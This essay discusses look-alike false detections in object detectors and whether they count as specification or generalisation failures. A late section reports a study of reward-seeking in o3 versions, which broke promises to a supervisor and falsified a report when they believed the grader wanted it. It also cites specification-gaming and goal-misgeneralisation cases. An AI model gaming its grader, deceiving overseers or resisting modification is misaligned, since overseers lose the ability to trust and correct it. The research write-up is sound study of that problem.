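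A single presence score for the whole picture cannot distinguish a buoy from a swimmer when both are in view. If a real swimmer raises the presence score to 0.95, a buoy with a match score of 0.80 gets a final score of 0.76. SAM 3 lets a user draw a box around a false detection and mark it as a wrong example, so that it can then suppress similar objects. In a simulation where users corrected both misses and false detections, three boxes raised the combined score by 21.6 points over the phrase alone. Because this requires a person to be watching, it is more suitable for labelling pictures than for an unattended alarm.

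### The same branch in thousands of photographs

The owner of a fixed camera can look for false detections that recur in the same place. Conservation biologists do this with MegaDetector, a free detector that finds animals, people and vehicles in camera-trap pictures. Wind can trigger these cameras by moving a branch, and if the detector mistakes the branch for an animal, it can repeat the error in thousands of photographs.

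Retraining has dealt with some of these mistakes. Version 5, released in 2022, added training pictures of bait stations, traps and lures, which often overlap with animals in the frame. But new pictures cannot cover every branch and rock at every site.

The documentation for MegaDetector's *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination package* describes how users can remove the rest. A program compares all the boxes from one camera and groups those that overlap almost completely. If a group has more boxes than a limit the user sets, the program treats it as suspicious. Users can exclude very large boxes from the search, since these often contain an animal that fills the frame, as well as people and vehicles.

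The program then produces a folder with a sample picture for each suspicious place. A person looks through the folder and deletes the pictures that show real animals. A second program removes every detection that the remaining pictures represent, so one decision can clear thousands of false detections. The documentation strongly advises against skipping the manual check.

The check matters because a real animal can also stay in one place. A deer may sleep under the same tree for hours, and a fox may return to the same bait station every night. A single sample can mislead the person, since it may show an empty branch while another photograph in the group shows a bird on it. The program can add a grid of other detections from the group to make this easier to spot.

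A school could use the same method for the sign that looks like a gun in the afternoon sun. But biologists review their photographs afterwards, when they can see everything they are about to remove. A live alarm would have to ignore future detections at that spot before anyone knew what they were. A real gun would usually produce a box of a different size or in a different position, but a gun whose box closely matched the sign's would raise no alarm.

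### What each repair needs to know in advance

| Repair | What it needs beforehand | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-negative mining | Footage that contains the look-alike | Look-alikes absent from that footage |
| A separate class | The look-alike's name and many boxed examples | Kinds that nobody has named |
| Retraining on near-target objects | Kinds of thing that resemble the target | Very close matches |
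| Filter for unfamiliar objects | Examples of known objects only | Unknown objects with familiar features |
| Second model | The target's name | Objects that mislead both models |
| Removing repeated detections | A fixed camera and a person to check | Look-alikes that move or appear once |

The first two depend on a list of look-alikes, which will probably never be complete. An owner with a good log can estimate how much is missing, using a method that statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate:

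chance that the next false alarm is a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of false alarms

If a school district has logged 1,000 false alarms and 60 kinds of object appear only once, the chance that the next false alarm involves a new kind is about 6 per cent. At 25 false alarms a day, the district would encounter a new kind more than once a day on average. The district should count repeated alarms from the same object only once, or one sunlit sign could make the list look nearly complete. The estimate also depends on the future resembling the past, and a Christmas dress-up day can produce objects that no one has logged.

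A list of look-alikes does not have to be complete if training on some of them also teaches the detector to reject others. The best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, whose main test shared no categories with the retraining photographs. Retraining alone still removed 48 to 85 per cent of the false detections, depending on the detector and its original training data.

The higher figures may exaggerate how well the repair transfers. In the driving case, the original images came from cars, while the retraining and test photographs were everyday pictures of objects. A detector could therefore have learned to report less in pictures that do not look like a road, without learning much about look-alikes. This shortcut would help much less in the VOC case, where the original images are also everyday photographs. Retraining alone removed 48 to 67 per cent there, which is probably a better guide.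 The two cases also have different classes, however, which may explain part of the gap.

Tests of filters can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues checked whether PLUM could tell known from unknown images using only boxes with no object in them. A score of 50 is chance level, and three of their four tests came within 6 points of it. The fourth, which used VOC classes and OpenImages, gave 73.5, so PLUM was partly separating the two collections of photographs instead of the objects. They also cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects came from the same collection.

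In the VOC case, most of the mistakes that remained after both retraining and filtering involved objects that closely resembled the target. YOLOv10 still labeled a white tiger cub as a cat, a narrow bench as a chair, and a bear sculpture in clothes as a person. It also labeled a monkey on grass as a bird, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the background.

To find out how far retraining helps on the road, researchers could film horses, statues and mannequins from a moving car, retrain the detector on some of these kinds and test it on the others. They would also need to film real pedestrians in the same streets, to check that the retrained detector did not miss more of them than before.

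## Is this a specification failure?

After retraining on 100 photographs of horses, a driving detector stopped reporting most other horses as pedestrians. The network could evidently learn the difference, but its original training had never required it to. Whether that is a specification failure depends on how broadly "specification" is defined, and researchers differ on this. The answer matters in practice because a bad labelling rule, a missing kind of picture and a picture too blurred to identify need different remedies.

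### The case for blaming the specification

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe AI systems that satisfy the literal terms of a task without doing what the designers wanted. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. The fault was in the reward, since the learning algorithm had worked well.

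A rescue service wants a detector that ignores buoys. If no training image contains a buoy, the design specification omits this requirement, so on this argument it is incomplete.

These mistakes are a specification failure only if the choice of images counts as part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" in this broad sense, which includes a system's training environment as well as its reward. They also note that designers' false assumptions are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". For example, a team that films swimmers off an empty beach could easily overlook buoys.

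The two cases still differ. Training directly encouraged the robot arm's wrong behaviour by rewarding it for flipping the block, whereas nothing rewarded the swimmer detector for reporting a buoy.

### The case for blaming generalisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied a system whose reward was correct. They trained a program, called an agent, to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

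Two rules, "reach the coin" and "run to the right", had earned the same reward on every training level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives that name to cases like this, in which a system receives correct feedback in training and keeps its abilities in a new setting, but uses them to do the wrong thing. The paper uses the 2018 DeepMind scheme to distinguish these cases from specification gaming, which results from a gap between the ideal and design specifications. Goal misgeneralization results from a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

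Some image classifiers have relied on features that merely accompanied the target in their training images. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because researchers had deliberately trained it on wolves in snow. Similarly, a swimmer detector that reports buoys may have learned something like "small round thing sticking out of the water", which agreed with the labels on every training image.

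The two accounts agree about what happened to the buoy detector but differ over whether a gap in the training images is a fault in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues would say it is. Shah and colleagues define the design specification as the function that scores the system's answers, so in their view the specification can be correct even when the training images are too limited to determine what the detector learns. This narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a team that must change its labelling rule from one that must find new pictures. A detector can also need both, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have an imperfectly specified goal and also generalise badly.

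### The case for ordinary error

Some mistakes have other causes. If a distant swimmer and a distant buoy produce the same few grey pixels, no rule based on those pixels can separate them, and better labels would not help. A detector may also be too small for the task, or its training set may contain some examples of an object but too few to learn from.

People make such mistakes too, including the annotators who label benchmarks. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the objects in 500 COCO photographs. Of the benchmark's "yes" answers, 9.3 per cent were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Most of the wrong answers arose because the picture contained something similar or related to the named object.

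An apparent mistake may also be a correct detection of an object that the annotators missed, so researchers should check that a detection is false before trying to explain it. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people search four well-known datasets again for objects the original annotators had left out. The number of annotated objects in COCO's 5,000 validation images rose from 36,781 to 51,487, partly because the new annotations split up groups that the old ones had boxed together.

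### Three tests

One test for a specification failure is whether the training loss would penalise the mistake if someone added the picture to the training set and annotators labelled it by their existing rules. If those rules make the wrong answer count as right, the specification is at fault, and adding more pictures labelled the same way would make the problem worse. If the loss would penalise the mistake, the rules are sound and the mistake has another cause.

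The answer is sometimes unclear even to the developers. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This would be goal misgeneralisation if the raters who judged its answers in training would have marked that answer down. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred it. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues did not settle the question.

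**Would more data from the same source remove the mistake?** If so, the detector had seen too few examples. In CoinRun, more data would not have helped. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they used nearly 100 million different training levels, all with the coin at the right, and the agent still ran past the coin when they moved it. Another 100 million such levels would not have distinguished going to the coin from going right. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the result by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

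A few contrary examples are not always enough. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner. These agents still relied on the location unless the region was quite large. Similarly, a swimmer detector might still report buoys as swimmers after training on footage that contains one or two buoys.

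**Can people tell the objects apart from the same pixels?** If they cannot, the picture is probably ambiguous. This is not certain, because networks can use patterns that people do not see, as the experiment with relabelled dogs and cats showed. One way to run this test is the method used by Penquitt and colleagues, who showed each boxed object to at least 11 annotators, let them say that they could not tell what it was, and recorded how the answers divided. In some collections, annotators were more likely to choose a class if the question had proposed it, so a fair test should not begin by asking, "Is this a gun?"

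Even if people can tell the objects apart, the network may be too weak to. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training it from scratch. By that standard, the driving detector was largely capable of telling horses from pedestrians, since tuning it on 100 photographs removed most of the errors.

### Four mistakes compared

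| Mistake | Would the loss penalise it? | Would more data from the same source remove it? | Can people tell? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linesman's head as a ball | Almost certainly | Probably | Yes, in the broadcast | Ordinary error |
| Buoy as a swimmer, with no buoys in training | Yes | No | Yes nearby, no far away | Generalisation failure nearby, ordinary error far away |
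| Snack bag as a gun | Almost certainly | Unknown | Disputed | Undecided |
| Person on a poster as a pedestrian | Depends on the dataset | No | Usually | Specification, if it is a mistake at all |

The linesman's head is less like the buoy than it first appears, because football footage is full of heads, and a ball detector trained on matches has had many chances to learn that they are background. The Inverness match was unusual in combining a bald head, low sun, a yellow ball and a camera angle that seemed to put the linesman on the pitch. Footage of enough matches would include this combination, so a shortage of examples is the most likely cause. The answer would change if Pixellot had trained its software only on, say, white balls in covered stadiums, and the company has not published its training data. Its quick repair doesn't show the cause either, because a rule about the touchline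 could have fixed the camera without any retraining.

The buoy example is invented, so we know the training data and the tests have definite answers. An annotator who followed the existing rules would leave a buoy unboxed, and the loss would penalise the detector for reporting it. More film of the same empty beach would not help. At close range, mistaking a buoy for a swimmer is a generalisation failure in the narrow sense. Farther out, where even people see only a speck, adding pictures of buoys would also lower the detector's scores for some swimmers.

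The snack bag is the hardest case to classify. A developer of gun detectors is unlikely to tell annotators to mark snack bags as guns, so the labelling rule was probably sound. More training data of the same kind might have helped, depending on where Omnilert got its pictures. Footage from ordinary school cameras would eventually include many students holding snacks, while staged pictures of guns might include none.

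People disagreed about what the image showed, although some of them also had a video. It would be easy to test whether the image is ambiguous by showing it to a dozen people who had not heard of the case and asking them what the student was holding. If half of them answered "a gun", the detector's mistake would look like an ordinary error on an ambiguous picture. If nearly all of them saw a bag, the fault would more likely lie in the training data or the network.

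### A person on a poster

With the poster, the first test gives different answers for different datasets, because their makers adopted different rules.

In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) added boxes around people to 5,000 street photographs. They asked annotators to mark "fake humans", such as people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, as regions to ignore. The training program did not use these regions as examples of background, and the test did not count detections there as mistakes.

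*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) labels posters and reflections as a separate class in images from 31 European cities. It counts a poster detected as a pedestrian as an error "due to application considerations", but notes that other users could easily choose to ignore such detections. Posters and reflections were among the hardest errors to remove. They made up a growing share of the remaining false detections as the researchers raised the threshold to allow fewer per image.

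*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a large public image collection in which annotators drew boxes around drawings, cartoons and statues, labelled each as the thing it depicts, and tagged the box "depiction". The tag applies to 5.45 per cent of the training boxes, or about 800,000. A developer who uses all the boxes for people and ignores the tag therefore trains the detector to report statues as people.

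| Dataset | Rule for a person on a poster | Effect of reporting the poster as a person |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Region to ignore | None |
| EuroCity Persons | Separate class for depictions and reflections | Counts as an error in the test |
| Open Images | Boxed as a person, tagged as a depiction | Counts as correct unless the developer uses the tag |

COCO appears to have no consistent practice for labelling likenesses and reflections. Bolya and colleagues found action figures without a "person" box and reflections of objects without boxes, and classed these cases as ambiguous. Annotators can misapply even a clear rule. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, reports that annotators had labelled figures on posters and reflections on cars as a distant group of people.

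Which of these rules is right depends on what the detector is for. A car that brakes for a poster could cause a crash, so its designers need the EuroCity rule. A program that blurs people in street photographs before publication can safely blur a few posters too, and its designers may prefer a detector that treats printed and real faces alike. Someone who wants to find every portrait in a museum's photographs needs the Open Images rule without the tag. The same answer for the same pixels would be a mistake in the first use, harmless in the second and correct in the third.

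Until someone states the detector's purpose, there may be no fact about whether it was wrong. The makers of a general dataset may have had no particular use in mind, so the problem goes further than the usual complaint that designers failed to write down what they wanted. A carmaker that uses a detector trained on such data also adopts someone else's labelling rule, perhaps without knowing what it is.

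### What carries over to more capable AI

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often use simple vision systems as illustrations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with the CoinRun agent and a classifier that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia, then turns to large language models, which, like these other trained systems, can give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

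Part of the comparison holds well: in each case, training signals shape the behaviour, and the designers' wishes matter only as far as those signals express them. When two rules earn the same score in training and testing, nobody can tell from the score which one the system has learned. The difference appears when the system meets a situation where the rules give different results, often after people have begun to rely on it.

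*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system pursues the wrong goal, better planning can make the result worse. Something similar can happen with a drone whose detector treats every small round object in the water as a swimmer. A sharper camera would let the detector find buoys from farther away, and the drone would fly to more of them.

The comparison does not extend to what the system does with its score. A typical detector takes in a frame and returns boxes. It has no information about who will check them and does not plan for the next frame. During training, an algorithm uses the loss to adjust the network, but the network does not receive the loss as an input or act to lower it. A language model can know a good deal about how developers train and test such models, which makes another kind of failure possible.

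Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this failure reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the usually automatic process that scores its answers. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-behaved one, so the researchers had to change what the model believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

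The researchers worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no example of the behaviour to imitate.

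Both copies then took a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
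| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, and in 14 coding tests where the parties disagreed only about harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less when the grader was not one of the two parties, which makes it unlikely that the later models had merely become more responsive to the documents in general.

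The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. It is still strong evidence of a failure that has no counterpart in a ball detector like Pixellot's, which has no belief about a grader for the experiment to change.

The failures also differ in how well retraining can correct them. The rule the rescue service wanted and the rule the detector learned give different answers for a picture of a buoy, so once developers add the picture to the training data, the loss penalises the wrong rule. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader wants will give the rewarded answer on the new examples too. Højmark and colleagues argue that training then has nothing to penalise, so more varied examples may not remove the reward-seeking. Some models might also satisfy the grader to avoid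 being modified, although this experiment did not test for that. Retraining a detector can fail or make it miss more real targets, but the detector does not try to prevent the change.

A security company could have a language model review a detector's alerts. The model might mistake a bag for a gun, as the detector did, or it might approve the alert because it had learned that its grader preferred caution. Training it on more pictures of bags could correct the first fault but might not correct the second.

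### Whether to call it misalignment

"Misalignment" usually means that an AI system pursues something other than what its designers intended. One objection to using the word for look-alike errors is that every classifier makes mistakes. If a detector that reports a bird as a drone is misaligned, so is a spam filter that blocks a wedding invitation, and the word no longer distinguishes the systems that people have reason to fear.

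Research on goal misgeneralisation gives this objection some support. Shah and colleagues apply the term only to systems that remain competent at something. In one of their examples, an existing agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, and they did not count this as goal misgeneralisation. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner and lost points at each wrong sphere, which did meet their definition.

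Failures of ability and failures of goal are harder to tell apart in a detector. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for systems that learn from labelled examples. One could describe any detector, however bad, as perfect at finding whatever it happens to report. To avoid this, Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the system did nearly as well as possible at some other non-trivial task. A swimmer detector would meet that standard if it reliably reported buoys, beach balls and seals' heads, since "find small round things in the water" would describe its behaviour well. If it reported one buoy in five with no visible pattern, it would simply be a poor detector.

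Defenders of the comparison can reply that the cause matters more than the name. The buoy detector and the CoinRun agent both learned a rule that fitted their training data and failed when the situation changed. The same remedy works on both, since a few well-chosen examples corrected most of the horse errors and greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Detectors are also useful evidence of how often such failures occur in practice. Shah and colleagues admit that they and others designed many of their examples to fail, so those examples are weak evidence of frequency. Look-alike errors in working detectors arise without anyone setting them up, and an owner with a good log can count them.

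The reply works for the close-range buoy and similar mistakes. It does not cover errors on ambiguous pictures, which have a different cause, or the poster, where the designers may not have decided what they wanted. Errors with the same cause can also differ in how dangerous they are. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about systems that plan, or that behave differently when they believe someone is checking, and counting buoy errors cannot show how common such systems will be. "Generalisation failure" is a better name for the buoy error because it identifies the cause without suggesting that the detector wants anything.
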